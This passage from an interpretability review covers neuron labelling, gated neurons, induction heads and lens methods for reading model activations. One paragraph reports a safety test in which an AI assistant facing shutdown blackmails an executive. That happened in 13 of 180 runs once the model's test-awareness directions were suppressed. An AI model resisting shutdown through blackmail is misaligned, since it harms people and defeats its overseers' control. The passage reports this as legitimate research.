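Polysemantic neurons may also have causes other than a shortage of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose incidentally, from sparse regularization (a training penalty that pushes values towards zero) or from noise. If this happens in language models, a neuron with unrelated triggers is poor evidence that the layer is short of dimensions.

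A neuron that seems polysemantic may have a simple trigger that the researcher has missed. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and about money could be mixing two meanings or just responding to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that shared word forms distort common measures of superposition. In the 12-layer models it examined, including GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the MLP neurons in any layer clearly distinguished between senses of the same word. So at least some of the overlap attributed to superposition probably comes from repeated words.

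Even so, superposition is the most useful explanation available, because it predicts that features lie along directions other than the neurons and that we might be able to recover them. The evidence for it in the MLP layers of real language models is less direct than the pentagon example suggests.

### Labelling neurons in recent models

In 2020, Geva and colleagues' students found a pattern for every neuron they examined. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found patterns for far fewer neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One of the researchers looked at the ten texts that most activated each of 50 random neurons, without knowing which method had produced each set, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons. Six responded to surface features such as a particular word or punctuation, and eight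 to a broader concept.

The two studies used different models, layers and standards, so they don't show that neurons have become harder to understand. Requiring a neuron to have a clear pattern overall is much stricter than requiring three texts out of 25 to share one, and it is also closer to what we need to explain a neuron.

The features of a sparse autoencoder were hardly clearer, with 35 of 50 unclear. The phrase "nearly as interpretable" in the paper's title is based on this comparison, and here it mostly means that both were hard to interpret. With one annotator and 50 examples per method, small differences mean little.

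Ye and colleagues also used an automatic test, in which a language model describes what activates a neuron and then uses the description to predict the neuron's activity on new texts. Gemma's neurons scored 0.71 out of 1, while neurons in an untrained, randomly initialized model scored 0.68. The gap was wider in Llama 3.1 8B (0.75 against 0.66), but a high score on this test isn't enough to show that training gave a neuron a meaning.

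*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It groups inputs into clusters and measures how much of a neuron's total activation comes from the cluster it specializes in. It finds that a substantial fraction of MLP neurons are specialized and respond mainly to their own cluster, although some specialized neurons also respond to inputs outside it.

### Gated neurons

Most recent open models have replaced GPT-2's MLP layer with a gated one. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several versions, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as users of the one called SwiGLU. Its neurons have two input vectors, $g_n$ and $u_n$, and the layer's output is

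$$m = \sum_n \mathrm{Swish}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)\, v_n, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU. The output is still a sum over neurons, each with one output vector, but the meaning of an activation changes.

If $g_n \cdot x = 2$ and $u_n \cdot x = 3$, the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If $u_n \cdot x$ is −3 instead, the activation is −5.28, and the neuron subtracts its output vector $v_n$ instead of adding it. A ReLU neuron can't do this because its activation is never negative. A list of the tokens that $v_n$ promotes therefore describes the neuron's effect only when its activation is positive. Which activations count as positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $u_n$ and $v_n$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Researchers who collect only the largest positive activations may miss the inputs on which the neuron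 subtracts $v_n$.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied the three vectors in 12 models. The two input vectors are usually close to perpendicular, yet both often match the same concept. They call this double checking. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A neuron with these two input vectors responds strongly only when both coordinates are positive, so it picks out the concept more precisely than a single vector could. (It also responds weakly when both are negative, since Swish is then slightly below zero and the product of two negatives is positive.)

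They also compared what neurons respond to with what they add. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons have an output vector that clearly resembles one of their input vectors or its opposite, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. Most of these neurons strengthen a direction already present. In the last few layers, neurons more often weaken the direction they respond to. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found such weakening neurons mainly in the early layers, so conclusions about GPT-2's neurons may not hold for gated models.

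Small negative values of Swish can matter too. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B usually suppresses "again", but when "again" is only a weak candidate, the gate is slightly negative and the neuron promotes it instead. Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies for being easy to interpret, so this neuron may not be typical.

Gating also adds a multiplication that must be handled when freezing. The usual way of assigning credit multiplies each factor by the output's sensitivity to it. For a product $ab$, this gives each factor a credit of $ab$, so the credits sum to $2ab$, twice the true total. Arora and colleagues halve the credit at such products so that the shares sum to $ab$. This is another convention, since there is no unique way to split a product between its factors.

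### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

A neuron with a clear role in one kind of text may have a different role in another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this on three Llama 3 models with sums written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Earlier work had found that such models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which different neurons respond to different regularities, such as a result in a certain range or with a certain remainder.

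For each format, they ranked neurons in the later layers of Llama 3 8B by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on another problem. The rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less among lower-ranked neurons. They then kept only the shared neurons and set the other late MLP neurons to their average activations. The model retained nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction once the shared sets held roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Because they left attention and the earlier layers intact, the shared neurons perform only the final part of the computation.

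The model solved some problems in one format but got them wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of these errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses the same circuit in all three formats and that failures come from wrong activations within it.

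Part of this has a simpler explanation. The copied activations come from late layers at the final token, where a linear probe can already recover the correct answer for most problems, so the transfer may just copy an answer the model has already computed. The transfer shows that later layers can use these neurons' output in either format, but it doesn't show that the neurons computed the answer the same way in both formats.

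The researchers' classification supports a weaker conclusion. They assigned each shared neuron to one or more families of heuristics, separately for each format. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, ranging from 53.9% for addition to 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher, since 75% of the families assigned in either of two formats were assigned in both. The models thus seem to rely on many of the same neurons across formats, but what a given neuron responds to often changes somewhat with how the problem is written.

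## What the weights of small attention-only models show

A trained model's weights are the same for every text, so a researcher who can read them learns something about every possible input, including untested ones. Individual weights mean little because the axes of the residual stream, queries and values are arbitrary. Path expansion avoids this problem by multiplying weight matrices into products that relate tokens to tokens. Elhage and colleagues applied it to models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers, mostly with 12 heads per layer.

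### Skip-trigrams in a one-layer model

In a one-layer model, path expansion gives each head an expanded QK matrix of attention scores and an expanded OV matrix of effects on the logits. Two entries with the same source token, one from each matrix, describe a three-token pattern that Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. The source token appears somewhere earlier, the destination token is the current one, and the output token is a candidate for the next one.

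One example is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", Israel's parliament. The QK entry for "K" and "Israel" is large, so the head attends from "K" back to "Israel". The OV entry for "Israel" and "nes" is also large, so attending there raises the logit of "nes".

When Elhage and colleagues searched the matrices for large entries, they mostly found copying, in which a token that receives attention raises its own logit. The attention comes mainly from tokens that the copied token could plausibly follow. Some copying makes up for quirks of the tokenizer. For example, " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

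### Measuring copying with eigenvalues

To count copying heads without inspecting every entry, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For the expanded OV matrix, an eigenvector is a weighted mixture of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attention to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture, as when plural words promote other plural words. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. A simple copying score is

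$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 when every eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is positive and −1 when every one is negative. The calculation is cheap despite the size of the matrix. Its rank is at most 64, so no more than 64 eigenvalues differ from zero, and one can get them from the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$.

By this kind of measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy to a significant degree. But a high score doesn't guarantee that each token promotes itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV matrix

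$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

where columns are source tokens and rows are outputs. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is a perfect 1, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal (here 3), so a positive total means only that tokens promote themselves on average.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and treat positive eigenvalues as strong but not conclusive evidence of copying. They also checked the diagonal entries and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, and both measures agreed with the eigenvalues. It's unclear, though, what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms but doesn't reproduce any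 particular token.

### The "keep … in bay" error

The two matrices also predict a specific mistake. A head's attention weight depends on the source and the destination, but the OV entry that it multiplies depends on the source and the output. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function of three tokens as

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

Suppose a head has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It gives "keep" a weight of 0.8 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and the OV entries for "keep" are 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay". The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

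| Current token | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| "at" | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The model should raise only "in mind" and "at bay", but the head also raises "in bay" and "at mind". No weights for this one head can avoid the problem, because each row must be a multiple of the other. Two heads could handle one phrase each, but the second head might be more useful elsewhere.

Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the trained matrices. They suspect that the model still performs better with the shared head, but they didn't measure how much the errors increase its loss. The mistake may rarely appear in generated text, because the direct path can give "bay" a low logit after "in". Still, it is a good argument for reading weights, since someone testing the model on ordinary sentences would have little reason to try "keep in bay".

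### What the tables leave out

Each expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, as many as the full bigram table. Each of the twelve heads has two such matrices, so a full description of the layer takes about 60 billion numbers. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database. They know how the model uses each entry, but there are far too many entries to keep in mind.

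Single entries can also be misleading. A head may have a zero where one would expect a large value, because another head already performs that function. Attention scores also aren't comparable between destination tokens, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores within one row.

Softmax causes a deeper problem, which Elhage and colleagues mention only in a footnote. The 0.8 that "in" gives to "keep" depends on all the visible tokens, not just those two, because they compete for the same attention. For example, a head might link related nouns in news articles but attend even more strongly to Python keywords, from which it copies almost nothing. Its noun patterns would look the same in the tables but have hardly any effect in a Python file. This competition lets a one-layer model learn rules about combinations of earlier tokens that no sum of skip-trigrams can express. Working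 out what a head does in practice therefore requires knowing which tokens occur together, and the weights don't contain that information.

### An induction head, step by step

A second attention layer makes a more general kind of copying possible. Suppose a text contains "green lamp" and, many words later, "green" again. An induction head at the second "green" attends to "lamp" and raises the logit for "lamp". In a one-layer model, the attention score between "green" and "lamp" can depend only on those two tokens and their positions, not on what came just before "lamp". *Attention with Markov* studies transformers trained on random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and reports that those with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads while those with one layer couldn't.

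The two-layer circuit begins with a previous-token head in the first layer. At "lamp", this head attends one position back and copies information about "green", so the stream at "lamp" becomes

$$x_{\text{lamp}} = e_{\text{lamp}} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{green}}$$

The induction head in the second layer computes its keys from this stream. At the later "green", its query comes from $e_{\text{green}}$, and the score for "lamp" includes the key-composition term

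$$e_{\text{green}}^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{green}}$$

The term is large if the product of the two matrices matches each token with itself. The head then attends to "lamp", and its OV matrix copies that token to the output. The key uses the information about "green" and the value uses the information about "lamp".

The model can do this without having seen "green lamp" in training. The copying heads of a one-layer model depend on learned statistics about which token can follow which, whereas an induction head can use a pair of tokens that appears for the first time in the prompt. If the current token hasn't occurred earlier in the text, the induction head attends to the first token and adds very little.

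GPT-2 also seems to have a version of the induction circuit that uses query composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* describes how the earlier head attends from the second "green" to the first and copies the first one's position vector. The induction head then uses that position in its query to attend to the token after the first "green". The models that Elhage and colleagues studied couldn't do this because their residual streams didn't contain position vectors.

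### Testing the explanation

Elhage and colleagues first ran their two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics don't help predict random tokens, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This check requires running the model, so it supplements reading the weights.

They then calculated eigenvalues for the OV matrix and for the key-composition term. The theory predicts positive values in both, because an induction head must copy what it attends to and match identical tokens. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong key composition, but that didn't guarantee the result, because they measured strength by the size of the matrix product, which doesn't determine the signs of its eigenvalues.

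Lastly, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measures how much different paths lower the loss, keeping the attention patterns frozen throughout. The first run withholds every head's output from the residual stream, which leaves only the direct path. The second run adds the outputs that the heads produced in the first, which brings in paths through a single head, and each further run allows paths through one more head. Virtual heads turned out to matter little in this model, and among the single heads, those in the second layer mattered most. Because the patterns stay fixed, the test removes only value composition and leaves the induction circuit intact.

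The published correction to the composition diagram changes part of this account. The faulty software had measured how much an induction head's query reads from the directions that a previous-token head writes to. This measure picks out induction circuits but hides other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

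A replication suggests that the simple account is incomplete. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes the work in a comment published with Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. His group replaced the attention patterns of heads in similar two-layer models with idealized ones, and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from deleting the head. Attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, recovered only about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

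### A model with 64 entries per matrix

Vocabulary size is less of an obstacle for models trained on a single small task. Adhikari's models are trained to output the name of whichever of two people a prompt mentions only once. Their vocabulary has eight tokens, so each expanded matrix has 64 entries. In the one-layer model with two heads, the OV eigenvalues are consistent with the roles that the heads' outputs suggest. The head that adds both names together has a copying matrix. The head that separates the names has some positive eigenvalues and some complex ones with negative real parts, so it copies in some directions and inverts in others.

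Adhikari's reading of the QK matrices is less convincing. The second head's matrix has a large negative eigenvalue of about −17.5, which Adhikari interprets as strong suppression. But the eigenvalues depend on all eight rows of the matrix, and only one row can affect the answer, because the model answers at the same marker token in every prompt.

Adhikari also reports that the second head shifts its attention towards whichever of the first two names isn't repeated. Within one layer, this can't be a response to the repetition. "John Mary Mary" and "John Mary John" start with the same two names in the same places, so each of those names gets the same score from the marker in both sequences. The third name can take attention away from both, but it can't change the ratio between them. An average over many names can still show a shift if some names attract much more attention than others. When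 a high-scoring name is repeated, the second copy takes attention from the first, which lowers the average weight on the first occurrence.

GPT-2 small uses a much more elaborate circuit to identify the indirect object in ordinary sentences. Adhikari suggests that the pressure of learning many tasks at once may make such circuits more complex than the task requires. But the fixed template also makes the task easier. A model that copies the names in the first two slots and subtracts the name in the third scores the correct name 1 and the other name 0. This doesn't work when names can appear anywhere in a sentence.

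Adhikari's two-layer model, with one head per layer, solves the task by composition. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%. Subtracting it from the values lowered accuracy by 93%, and subtracting it from the keys lowered it by 27%. The abstract says the composition mainly involves queries and keys, but by these figures queries and values appear to matter most.

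### Induction heads and in-context learning

This way of reading weights doesn't extend easily to full-sized models. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their equations, although their trained models used it, and they had no comparable method for MLP layers. Many heads in ordinary models exchange information with MLP layers, so the method can only partly explain even the attention weights, which make up a third of each block's parameters.

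Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more context. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

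"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and the loss curve had a visible bump. A 0.4 reduction in loss means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

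This evidence is correlational, since anything else that formed in the same window could be responsible. Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. The experiment shows that this mechanism is enough to produce the jump, but larger models could also rely on other mechanisms.

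The most direct evidence comes from deleting single heads in models of up to six layers. In those without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues kept the attention patterns of later heads unchanged when they deleted a head, so this test can't register the contribution of previous-token heads, which work through those patterns. They didn't run deletions on the larger models, and graded their own evidence accordingly:

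| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also found suggestive examples in large models. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also attended to the matching word when the model translated between English, French and German. Its prefix-matching score was 0.85, but its copying score was only 0.20. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later identified heads that copy whole words or concepts and work alongside those that copy tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise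 have repeated verbatim.

### What later experiments changed

The in-context learning score ended up at about 0.4 in models of every size, from two layers to forty. That is odd if the score measures what most people mean by in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured the score and this ability separately in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose average output on a task can restore correct answers when the examples have the wrong labels.

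Some heads score fairly high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy on few-example tasks only about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads reduced it sharply. Disabling induction heads had the larger effect on the loss-based score, at least in models above 345 million parameters. The two studies measured different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to.

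Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, and speculated that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by suppressing copying during training. They trained a billion-parameter model and left out of the loss every token that an earlier repeated pair would predict, which was 31.7% of all tokens. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in a normally trained model, and the abrupt change in training disappeared. Leaving out the same number of random tokens had almost no effect on copying.

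The model still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy, such as giving Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. Over 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers removed examples that happened to share the correct answer, it scored 22.1%, against the normal model's 15.1%. The scores are low and some prefix matching remained, so the experiment doesn't rule out that weak induction heads help. But it shows that a model can learn these tasks without the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues observed.

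Even for copying, a high induction score doesn't show how much a model depends on a head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured scores of 0.87 to 0.98 for the top induction head in eight small open models, against about 0.01 expected by chance. Deleting that head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Deleting the MLP layer in the same block did comparable or greater damage.

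## Decoding the residual stream between layers

Few models are small enough for researchers to understand by multiplying out their weights. With larger models, researchers more often run a prompt and decode the residual stream partway through the layers. Methods that translate the stream into tokens from the model's vocabulary are called lenses. A lens reading describes the activations on only one text, but it covers everything that the attention and MLP layers have written to the stream up to that point.

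### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed the simplest lens in 2020. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the stream $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. Because the stream is a running sum, decoding it at this point amounts to direct logit attribution using only the terms added so far.

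In the two-dimensional "Paris" example, the stream after the head is (1.5, 1), so the logit lens favours "London" by 0.5. The MLP then turns this into a lead of 2 for "Paris". The logit lens correctly shows what the model would output without its MLP, but it does not show that the stream already contains what the MLP needs to produce "Paris".

Block 3's output stays in the running sum, but it may represent Paris along a different direction from the one the unembedding associates with "Paris". The logit lens assumes that the two directions are the same. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews evidence against this assumption. Activation statistics differ more between layers that are further apart, readings from early layers are unreliable and favour certain tokens, and the lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

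The assumption is safer near the output. The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) applies the logit lens to a 34-layer Gemma model on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers decode to filler words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for the change of coordinates in 2023. Their tuned lens learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, and applies them before the unembedding:

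$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting intermediate-layer predictions as better calibrated than those of the logit lens.

A lens that predicts the final answer well can still describe a layer's current contents poorly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On a question with Mars as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and mostly didn't show Mars. The logit lens showed Mars, but only in the upper layers.

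In roughly the first third of the model, the learned matrix changed almost nothing. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage there came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. So the better score in those layers reflects what text is like in general and is little evidence about the activations.

### The averaged Jacobian

Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. A nudge to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$ passes through the remaining layers and changes the final stream at that position and at later ones. If the nudge is small enough, the change is a matrix times the nudge. This matrix is the Jacobian, and each entry is the derivative of one coordinate of the final stream with respect to one coordinate of the stream at layer $\ell$.

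The model is nonlinear, so the Jacobian is different for every prompt and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues take the average:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\; s \le t}\; \frac{\partial h_L^{(t)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(s)}}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and the average runs over source positions $s$, over the same and all later positions $t$, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text. It gives one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above:

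$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction in the residual stream at layer $\ell$.

The "Paris" model shows what the matrix does. (We again ignore normalization.) While its one MLP neuron is active, a stream of $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(x_1 - 0.5x_2,\; 3x_2)$, and otherwise the stream passes through unchanged. If the neuron is active on half of the fitting prompts, then

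$$J = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.25 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This maps the stream after the head, (1.5, 1), to (1.25, 2). The J-lens therefore favours "Paris" by 0.75, while the logit lens still favours "London". The J-lens doesn't recover the true final stream, (1, 3), because its average includes prompts on which the neuron is off.

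A Jacobian from one prompt reflects both how that text uses a concept and the model's general tendency to put the concept into words. Averaging over many prompts should keep only the general tendency. A J-lens readout is therefore a ranked list of tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to output across typical contexts, either immediately or later in the text, rather than a prediction of the next token.

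Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, explains why this method works differently from the tuned lens. A fitted map picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, including information that later layers have yet to compute. Suppose two features always occur together and the later layers use only the second. A regression can't distinguish them and may assign weight to the first, but the derivative with respect to the first is zero. Nanda adds that a tiny nudge is too small to cause further processing, so the Jacobian captures only what is already there. This is only roughly true, because in the "Paris" model the Jacobian includes the neuron's contribution whenever the neuron is active.

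### What the readouts contain at each depth

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. They applied the J-lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". At intermediate layers, the readout included tokens such as "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. When they asked the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied text. In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

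Other prompts gave the same sequence. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, they correspond to concepts that can persist over many tokens, and after that they match the next token. All three lenses agree in these last layers.

The noise in the early layers could mean that they hold nothing the model could put into words, or that they do hold such content but the averaged Jacobian can't decode it. One experiment suggests that the model itself changes around layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38 it stayed close to one country's activation or the other's and switched abruptly between them. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so the boundary isn't purely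 an artifact of the lens.

Even so, early layers are readable in some cases. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, applied the J-lens to the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. On questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, the state was among the top five tokens at the city's position from a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. The top token at "Dallas" was still "Dallas" for most of that stretch, so someone who looked only at the top token would have missed "Texas" in those layers.

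### Swapping one concept for another

A convincing list of words doesn't show that the model computes with them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore edited the stream along J-lens vectors. To exchange two concepts, they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and computed

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds how much of each vector $h$ contains, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If $h$ holds 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", then $h'$ holds 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays as it was.

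On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, each with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the intermediate produced the matching answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate (such as "spider") took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer (such as "8"), by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the explanation that the "spider" vector contains some of "8" and so changes the answer directly, because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

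Gurnee and colleagues also asked whether J-lens directions matter more than other directions that represent the same concept. Without using the lens, they built a vector for each concept by averaging activations on prompts that involve the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, which 16 or 25 J-lens vectors can reproduce, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only about 6–15% of the variance.

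| What they swapped | Naming an item the model had "thought of" | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A swap counts as successful in the first column if the new item reached the top five outputs, and in the second only if the new answer ranked first. The first column's evidence is partly circular, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The second column is better evidence, since the model never outputs the intermediate concept. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into J-lens directions.

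Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another should change the answer to any question about it, but did so in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed mainly when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, so the model may handle small numbers along directions that don't match their tokens.

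### Suppressing lens directions

For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Over the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The removal hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or judgements of grammar, and it changed next-token predictions on most ordinary text far less than on the two-hop questions. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

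They also used suppression on a safety evaluation in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and has evidence of the executive's affair. Sonnet 4.5 said it recognized the scenario as a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model said this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Nanda points out a simpler explanation, which is that removing these directions may just stop the model from writing the words, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" will continue differently. The two-hop results don't have this problem because they concern a single next token.

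Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens found the concept more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two of the sets, including the two-hop questions. On those questions, removing the J-lens direction for the concept disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions.

### An attempted replication on GPT-2

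An independent experimenter fitted the J-lens to GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, and posted the results online. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the remaining layer was nearly tied. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens gave this token a median rank between 1 and 43, while the J-lens ranked it in the thousands in early layers.

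The small fitting sample explains less of the J-lens's poor result than one might expect. The experimenter fitted the lens on only 30 sequences, and later on 150, instead of 1,000, but in Gurnee and colleagues' own tests on Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two. GPT-2 may need more, because a few extreme activations may distort the average. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the J-lens still lost at every layer.

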